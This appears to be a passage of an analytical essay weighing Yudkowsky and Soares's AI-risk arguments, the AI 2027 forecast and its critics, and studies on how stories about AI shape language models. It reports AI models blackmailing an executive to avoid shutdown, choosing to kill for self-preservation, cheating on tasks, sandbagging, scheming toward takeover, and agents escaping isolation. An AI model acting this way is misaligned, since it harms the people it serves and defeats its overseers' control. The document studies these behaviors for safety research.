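Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain very little information compared with its brain. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, slightly adjusts all the connections in an artificial neural network. They think gradient descent is more like a person's upbringing. Children raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for".

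A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that being able to change every connection is different from controlling what the network learns. Developers choose a fairly simple rule for scoring the AI's behavior and a standard procedure for making the adjustments. The reader argued that both are short enough to fit into DNA, so evolution could have used something just as precise. This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that AI training will go wrong the way evolution did.

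S.K. answered the point about upbringing by saying that many people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway. S.K. took the example partly from Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*, and was careful to add that Dreiser had based the novel on a real case. The real case is evidence about how people behave, and the novel made it better known without adding further evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares do use one parable, from the book's online supplement, as more than an illustration. To answer the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, they compare AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The parable shows that slow growth doesn't guarantee safety, but not that the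 extra time would be useless, because it assumes that the owners learn nothing while the dragons are small.

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers do learn, citing OpenAI's models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them and fixed their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the safety methods must eventually work on an AI that could kill everyone, and that nobody can practice this beforehand. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after this exchange, gives each side some support. OpenAI's first repair did not stop its agents, but the failure was not fatal, so the company had another chance to learn.

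S.K. also replied with the plot of *AI 2027*, in which researchers fail to notice that an intermediate model is misaligned. The plot is a good reason to ask anyone who relies on gradual improvement whether researchers would notice, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

### Six lines of evidence

Barnett and colleagues say that the chapter on training contains almost no research on real AI. Yudkowsky and Soares put more of it online, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They list six kinds of bad behavior:

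| What happened | Where |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail | Staged tests |
| Models from several companies chose to kill a person to preserve themselves | A scenario invented by Anthropic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks | Tests and ordinary use |
| Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler" | Public conversations |
| ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update | Ordinary use |
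| Chatbots fed some users' delusions | Ordinary use |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one would expect these behaviors if AI systems had "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviors are all distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and Hitler himself was human.

Both sides can be largely right because they are comparing different pairs of theories. An antisemitic outburst from an AI is more probable if AI is hard to make nice than if it is easy, so it is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view on that question. But an AI that had picked up human faults from human writing might behave the same way, so the outburst is only weak evidence that the AI's motives are alien.

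The same supplement contains stranger cases that fit the alien theory better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other AI models praised, and some models drifted into gibberish when left to talk to each other. S.K. adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals. People rarely do such things, so this behavior is harder to explain as imitation. But strange behavior isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith points out that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for goals people can understand, such as finishing a task.

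Human motives might not be much safer than alien ones. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay expected disaster if a single selfish human became superintelligent, and S.K. noted that having human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. If the misbehavior on the list is human, that weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from alien motives, but AI could still be dangerous because of its human ones.

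It is harder to resolve the dispute over whether AI's good behavior so far shows that its motives are good. Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring in. The cookies could be poisoned, they say, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train AI to sound friendly, so its friendly words are weak evidence of its motives. S.K. adds that current models couldn't take over the world if they tried, so they have no reason to try.

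These are good reasons to treat friendly behavior as weak evidence. But Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often want to have the evidence "both ways", counting bad behavior as a sign that alignment is hard without counting good behavior as a sign that it is easy. This is inconsistent, because if seeing bad behavior makes it more likely that alignment is hard, not seeing it must make that less likely. Suppose that serious misbehavior would appear in a test with probability 0.6 if alignment were hard and 0.3 if it were easy. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 2, and someone who began 50% confident that alignment is hard should move to 67%. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and they should drop to 36%.

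Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid this problem by using the six cases only as illustrations, but then they couldn't use them to support their theory. They come close to treating the cases as mere illustrations when they call current language models "noisy sources of evidence".

Even clear cases of misbehavior earn the book's theory less credit if others had already seen similar ones. One reader cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. Yudkowsky therefore can't claim to have discovered that machines exploit badly designed rewards. But the experiment does support what he says about training, at least for simple systems whose designers can see and fix the fault.

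### The alchemists and the king

Another parable in the book is about a kingdom where alchemists try to turn lead into gold. The king threatens to execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village, but many alchemists try anyway. Making gold stands for aligning a superintelligence, and the executions stand for what happens to humanity if the attempt fails.

A critic who had written a forum post against arguments that lack evidence read the parable in almost the opposite way. The critic took the gold to be godlike AI, which no company would ever manage to build, and the king's punishment to be the bankruptcy of OpenAI and its rivals. On this reading, the parable is a satire of the belief that superintelligence is coming. The critic was surprised to learn what Yudkowsky and Soares had meant, and concluded that a narrative can serve any purpose.

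The intended reading fits the details better, since a bankrupt company doesn't destroy its whole village. But the critic's mistake illustrates Cartwright's point that a parable needs an interpretation from outside the story. In both readings, people attempt something they don't know how to do, and the story doesn't show whether the impossible task is building a superintelligence or aligning one. It's also questionable whether the alchemists' task is impossible, because physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators. The alchemists were attempting something possible with a hopelessly inadequate theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's AI researchers are doing the same.

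The critic went further and claimed that the book relies entirely on narrative arguments, but S.K.'s summary shows that it doesn't. The critic also wanted the kind of evidence that supports public policy, such as results that other researchers have scrutinized and repeated. No claim about superintelligence can meet that standard yet, including the claim that it would be safe. The critic's practical advice is easier to defend: governments can prepare for AI disasters cheaply as part of general emergency planning, but they need stronger evidence before taking drastic measures.

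### "On Fleshling Safety"

In October 2025, a month after the book came out, Yudkowsky published a long dialogue, "On Fleshling Safety". Two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, discuss the primitive humans, or "fleshlings", of a distant planet. Trapaucius is confident that the fleshlings will be obedient and much like other minds. Klurl lists ways they might not be, and his examples are accurate because Yudkowsky based them on real human beings.

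One reader accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence. Yudkowsky had introduced the dialogue as nonfiction in a fictional frame, and the reader thought the frame let him use evidence he hadn't justified. Klurl, a character in the dialogue, has no way of knowing what humans will be like, but he keeps mentioning things that come true, so he seems much wiser than his arguments justify. The reader wrote a parody in which a character worries that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888. His friend gives increasingly silly reasons why it won't, and then it does. The friend was still right that the number was very unlikely, even though his reasons were bad.

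Another reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Klurl never predicts that his examples will come true. Klurl says only that Trapaucius has no right to rule them out, and a real counterexample is the best way to show that. The reader also proposed that a story is fair if it shows what usually happens. A story in which someone prays and wins the lottery is unfair because most people who pray don't win, but one in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair because people who take the class usually can. This test depends on what the world is like, so people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which stories about AI are fair.

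The defender has the better case about what the dialogue can logically show. The dialogue refutes Trapaucius's certainty, since one possible exception is enough to do that. The accuser is right that readers may take away more than this. The defender admitted that some might wrongly conclude that Klurl could foresee the details, but saw no simple way to prevent this without losing the benefit of familiar examples.

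A third reader objected that Yudkowsky, who wrote both sides of the dialogue, gave Trapaucius a weaker argument than the one his real opponents make. This problem would remain even if every example were fair. Trapaucius thinks that obedience is the natural condition of any mind. People who trust current AI models usually believe instead that the models learned about following instructions from human writing and that developers then trained them to do it.

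## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

Yudkowsky and Soares said that the Sable story wasn't a prediction, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was written as a forecast. It describes, often month by month, how AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027 and kill almost everyone in 2030. Its website gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". A forecast, unlike a counterexample, needs evidence that its events are likely.

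Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His co-authors were the highly ranked competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

### How the scenario was made

*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions and then brought in Alexander to help turn them into a narrative.

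Lifland described a messier process in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. He wrote a first draft of the scenario in early 2024. The team made its forecasts of computing power early and copied them into the story. It also listed the goals an AI might have before choosing one set for the plot. But the forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would then improve, came late. Lifland said these late forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

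To write the plot, the team started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again several times. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote a few of the drafts to make them more engaging.

When the work began, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, would arrive by 2027. By publication, this median had slipped to 2028, and other members of the team had later ones. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for AGI to arrive. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that events have about an 80% chance of moving more slowly.

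Lifland pointed out that a story made up of the likeliest outcome at each step will have too few surprises. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave such events out of every month, although the chance of at least one in three years is about 67%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, but each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

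### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027, and a race with a Chinese company, DeepCent, keeps OpenBrain from slowing down. Each new model helps build the next:

| Milestone | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|
| AI does the work of the best programmers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
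| AI does the same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researchers | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task | December 2027 |

In September, OpenBrain's safety team begins to suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

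In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. Agent-5 wins the trust of the American government, then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. Both governments think they have agreed to a peace treaty, but they have handed control to a joint AI called Consensus-1. Robot factories spread over the Earth until humans are in the way, and Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons.

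In the "slowdown" ending, researchers shut down Agent-4 and build safer models. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys its makers, who then dominate the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a more hopeful ending but don't recommend it, partly because so few people end up in charge of the AI.

### What Agent-4 wants

Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part was meant to teach honesty, which OpenBrain could check only in a few areas. Agent-4 therefore likes completing tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats rules the way a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. It doesn't hate people, which makes it much closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine than to a film villain. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that even the comparison with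 an executive risks making Agent-4 sound too human.

AI 2027 also avoids giving each copy of Agent-4 a fear of death. The copies don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in their work, but the group tries to preserve itself as companies do. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved similarly, volunteering for experiments that would probably end their runs. The scenario was less accurate about confinement. Agent-4 stays in its datacenter because escaping would be risky and unnecessary, whereas the real agents broke out of the isolation OpenAI had planned for them.

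The AIs still use very human methods. Agent-5 trades favors with senators and might blackmail a stubborn official. DeepCent's AI offers to betray China in exchange for a share of outer space. Such scenes give readers characters to follow, as a novel would. The danger in the story depends instead on training producing an AI with consistent long-term aims that conflict with people's. Lifland recalled that the team thought some kind of misalignment was likely, but gave the particular goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

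### How humans lose and how they win

In the race ending, humans never get a fight they could win, because Consensus-1 waits to attack until it is almost certain of success. Most people die within hours. This comes close to the sudden extinction that Bostrom found missing from films, except that the machines survive and colonize space.

In the other ending, humans win through about three months of detective work and research. They cut the connection that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, then question isolated copies about their past research. Because the copies can't coordinate, their lies contradict each other. With this evidence, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but researchers can read its plans. By studying what goes wrong, they find a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the right goals.

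Several of these steps require luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a footnote that Agent-4's scheming might very plausibly never have been caught. Lifland said that they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the politics realistic. The solution is quick partly because a slower one didn't fit the plot, so the scenario is not evidence that researchers could solve alignment in three months.

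In 2026, a reader on LessWrong examined *AI 2027* as science fiction and found old plots in both endings. In the race ending, the AI is a treacherous adviser, and humanity is the king who learns he has lost power only when the knife is in his back. In the slowdown ending, the superintelligence is a genie in a bottle that turns the threat of extinction into paradise. The reader also complained that *AI 2027* never considers whether it might be impossible to keep the genie in its bottle.

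A familiar plot can still describe something real, so each one needs checking against the reasons behind it. The reasons behind the treacherous adviser plot are fairly strong. Agent-5 waits because it would lose almost nothing by delaying a few years, but could lose everything in a failed coup. That argument can be judged without the story, and it is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, because such an AI would lose its chance by waiting.

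The happy ending is harder to defend, because it depends entirely on a training method that nobody has yet found. But the race ending also assumes that alignment is possible. Agent-4 has to make Agent-5 loyal to itself, which is the same problem OpenBrain's researchers face. If no one could solve it, Agent-4 would have good reason not to build a successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly recognize this, since they list the difficulty of aligning a successor among the reasons an AI might try to escape instead.

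### A leak and a vote

The crisis in the middle of the story is the part most shaped by drama. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Other tools show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The safety team writes a memo, someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the committee meets. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so humanity's survival depends on two people switching sides.

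The warning itself is more realistic than the vote. Each sign has an innocent explanation, and the tools that detect bad thoughts also give false alarms. Real investigators had similar trouble making sense of the Hugging Face break-in. After the vote in the race ending, weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies and the safety team writes more urgent memos, but the company ignores them. Humans probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, during a cheerful holiday season with a booming economy. By then, people mock safety researchers because their predictions of disaster haven't come true.

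Lifland said the team wrote two endings to show which decisions separate success from failure, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. A fork is a clear way to show such decisions, but it makes one meeting seem more important than the many choices before it. In March 2027, for example, OpenBrain lets its models stop reasoning in English and think in long lists of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* notes that if AI systems still reason mostly in honest English at this stage, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. The switch away from English may matter more than the vote, and both endings depend on it.

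### The timeline models

The most detailed criticism concerns the date. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the forecast of a "superhuman coder", the first milestone in the table. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal concluded that the models were much less rigorous than they looked.

One of them extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In early 2025, the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve in which this length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on). Infinitely many of these doublings would take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity around the end of 2028.

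The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder depends little on what AI could do at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The task length required of a superhuman coder also has little effect. One forecaster thought such a coder would need to handle tasks of a month and a half, while Lifland said ten years. If only working hours are counted, this curve reaches the second target less than eight months after the first, although the second is 80 times as long.

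A curve that fails in the long run can still be a good approximation for a few years, so titotal also checked it against the past. The models assume that AI is already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, they imply that research was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3% to 30%. A graph the team had shown the public did not come from the model. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit, with the superhuman coder arriving in less than a year, in about ten years or never.

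According to titotal, the team's preferred second model was no better. It appeared to start by fitting a curve to AI scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen. In the critique, titotal accuses the team of "stapling" rough models to short stories and treating the result as rigorous research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, promised to fix most of the mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They stood by their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and said their revised models still gave it a probability of roughly 25% to 40%. They also challenged others to improve on their forecast, which they called the best available, though the best available forecast could still be a poor one.

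The criticism is strong evidence that the models can't justify the date. But Lifland himself said that the models mostly explained a judgment the team had already made, so the criticism leaves the date no worse supported than his own account does. Readers who trusted the graphs were trusting the forecasters' intuition. The criticism doesn't cover what happens after the superhuman coder arrives, so it is no reason to think that a powerful AI would be safe.

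### Vividness and its audience

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected to the style. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called it "undeniably vivid" and compared it to a thriller, quoting a passage in which a troubled President wonders whether the AIs are flattering him before they betray him. A reader caught up in the President's worries gets no sense of how likely they are to come true. The website gives numbers in a side panel and separate supplements, but the narrative follows one path at a time. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, a newsletter article that draws on Marcus, goes further, calling the scenario speculative fiction presented as analysis.

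Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the *New York Times* columnist that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was really developing. The column doesn't report which steps in the forecast he meant. Davies is more specific in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, accusing the team of repeatedly citing reports that don't support their predictions. A commenter agreed that this would be bad practice but found titotal's objections more worrying.

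Some of the scenario rests on research. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models cheated to get higher scores during training, after writing "let's hack" in its reasoning. This is good evidence that training can teach an AI to satisfy its grader instead of its developers. It is much weaker evidence that such an AI would plan to take over a company, and even weaker evidence that it would succeed.

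Both endings of *AI 2027* are dramatic. The columnist also warned that someone who tries to hold people's attention with a dramatic story may miss boring outcomes, such as AI that generally behaves well and doesn't cause much trouble. This warning is close to Bostrom's good-story bias.

The drama did attract readers. In a passage that titotal quotes, the team reported almost a million website visitors within weeks, as well as talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended the scenario on the website while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to a later interview with Kokotajlo, puts the readership in the millions, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Marcus wrote more cautiously that Vance "claims to have read it". Neither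 account shows that the story changed Vance's mind or any policy.

Lifland was pleased with the attention but disappointed that many people fixated on the year in the title, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the team's median. He had also hoped for more good alternative scenarios. Lunt responded as the team wanted in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calling their predictions "way off" and publishing a rival set that people can check.

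### The record by late 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts later since AI 2027 was published. In the AXRP interview, recorded some months before its release in August 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, and he now gave 2032 for a slightly easier milestone. He added that impressive recent progress might bring these dates forward again.

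In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the change as a vindication and wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's revised forecast doesn't support that much confidence. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely year.

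Alexander judged the scenario favorably in *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), crediting it with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026. He was assessing his own team's work, but he was right that these agents had become important.

More precise comparisons suggest that progress has been fast but is behind the story's schedule. In the scenario, AI is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering by January 2027. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI has also said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March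 2028, seven months after AI surpasses human researchers in the story.

The length of tasks that AI can complete would also have to grow much faster than it has to match *AI 2027*. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, that length rose about 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026, to 12 hours. *AI 2027* suggested that by March 2027 AI might handle tasks that take a skilled person years. Reaching even one working year, about 2,000 hours, would require a further 167-fold increase in 13 months. The METR figures are also for tasks that AI completes about half the time, while the scenario requires 80% reliability. The trend could speed up enough, as the story assumes.

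A correct early prediction is weak evidence for the later parts of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the chapters up to the end of 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that the rest was much less certain. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the later events, in which AI rapidly improves itself and humans lose control. If capable coding agents had a 90% chance of appearing by 2026 in that case and a 60% chance otherwise, seeing them raises the 10% to about 14%. The increase is small because people who expected AI to be useful and harmless also expected better coding agents.

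Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", is better evidence of his skill. He correctly predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI that reasons step by step in words. He got some dates wrong, and in Alexander's judgment, a predicted rise in AI propaganda had not appeared by April 2025. But people remember this forecast because it did well, and success at predicting technology doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting the politics of a superintelligence.

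A missed date also leaves much of the story intact, since the same events could happen in 2031. The speed of the later steps matters more. In the story, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, which is why the committee has to decide so quickly. Lifland's median for roughly the same step is now two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. With ten years, researchers could repeat tests, governments could negotiate, and no single vote would be likely to settle the outcome.

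### Scenario scrutiny

The team has since defended stories as a way to test plans. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interest.

The best example comes from the team's own work on a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team noticed that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash program to the story to develop it, and the program became one of their real policy priorities. The discovery was useful whether or not the scenario was likely, because any such agreement would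 have the same gap.

Another example is less convincing. The team imagines a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and finds that it wouldn't help OpenBrain decide what to do about Agent-4. But the main problems in this scenario are misaligned AI and a race with China. The same law might work well in a future where criminals misuse AI. The team accepts this, and says that such disagreements at least show which future each side has in mind.

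One commenter also doubted that writers should assume governments follow their interests, and cited Trump's tariffs. The commenter thought a public insult from the Chinese leader could change American AI policy without changing American interests.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its method has drawbacks. A writer may become more confident after filling in the details, while still being confused about the parts the story skips. Readers can't tell which details the forecast depends on and may argue about trivial ones. The project thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario, and in a footnote it cites the simulation heuristic as a reason writers may overestimate the likelihood of futures they have described. Its remedy is to write many scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them. This makes plans more robust, but Tetlock's work with experts showed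 that imagining more futures can also make each one seem too likely.

The defense fits plans better than forecasts, and the team offered *AI 2027* as a forecast.

### AI 2040

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It describes what the team thinks governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. They make a deal that each side can verify, ban runaway self-improvement by AI and spend about a decade learning to align AI.

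Even in this slower future, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander called the plan a "wish list", while the AI Futures Project considers it plausible enough to aim for.

Before the new scenario appeared, Lifland explained how it would differ from *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the team tried to predict what governments would do and made optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers would solve alignment. In the new scenario, the team is optimistic about governments instead, and describes what it thinks would give a very high chance of success. This is a more cautious way to plan for the technical problem, but the story shows how to reach 2040 safely only if both governments accept the deal and neither cheats successfully.

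The plan also has to persuade people who don't read AI forecasts. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered who the plan was for, since politicians don't know or care about some of its exotic ideas. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discusses the most likely alternatives to Plan A, some of them disastrous, and how the two countries could reach an agreement.

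## AI models that learn from stories about AI

Companies now train language models on huge amounts of text, including novels, film plots and essays about the dangers of AI. If a model picks up habits from the AIs described in that text, a story about AI can help cause the behavior it describes. When Yudkowsky warned against fictional evidence in 2007, a screenwriter's choices had no effect on how real machines behaved.

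### How a model learns to play an AI

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters usually act. Suppose an engineer in a story reaches for a computer's off switch. If computers in the training text usually resist, a model that predicts well will predict that this one is likely to resist too, even if the model itself has no fear of being switched off.

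After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further, in what is called post-training, to answer consistently as one character. The forum post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* describes this character as the "helpful AI assistant", which the model simulates much as it would simulate anyone else. Because the assistant is also an AI, the model may fall back on what it learned about how AIs behave in general in situations that post-training didn't cover.

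### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small by current standards.

The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were each trained on ordinary text plus a large set of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one set and the aligned action in the other. AI models generated these documents in many forms, including research papers, news articles and science fiction.

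Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. One question came from the scene in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The model has to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503.

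The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results for the covered questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
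| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples made by far the biggest difference. They helped just as much on questions they didn't cover, so the model had not simply memorized the right answers. Post-training reduced the gap between this model and the first one from 36 percentage points to 25.

The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. Removing that text from the training data lowered the score from 45% to 31%, but guessing would give 50%, so the model trained with the text was not far from guessing. That model also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Since each question appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the score toward 50% and may explain part of the gap.

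The misaligned examples raised the score slightly at first, but after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. The timing of the examples also mattered. When the researchers added them only at the very end of pretraining, the score rose to 74% and was still 43% after post-training.

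In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues added thousands of stories with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Fiction alone did much less than the full mixture of documents. Much of the stories' text was scenery and plot, and their situations resembled the test questions much less. The main finding therefore concerns writing about AI in general and is only weak evidence about the effects of novels and films.

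Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting, and the models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once.

### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

Anthropic had already seen worse behavior in larger models. In tests it published in 2025, a model working for a company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude, Anthropic's model, threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair. According to Anthropic's report, reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested were willing to do something harmful in at least some of the tests. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

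Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training in good behavior had accidentally rewarded this kind of conduct.
- The model had picked it up from other training, such as training in practical skills.
- Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

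They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests it acted on its own with access to email. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that a model is less safe when it plays another AI than when it plays the character its developers trained.

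Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
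| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also resembled the tests less, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

Another experiment used stories, which none of these remedies did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the documents alone. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories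 helped.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they did not train a Claude without science fiction to see whether it still blackmailed people. When Anthropic publicized the work on social media, it more confidently blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

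Critics offered two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have learned blackmail from stories about people, and acted like an employee who is about to lose his job. Or its training in practical skills may have given it a slight tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many good examples could have corrected the problem.

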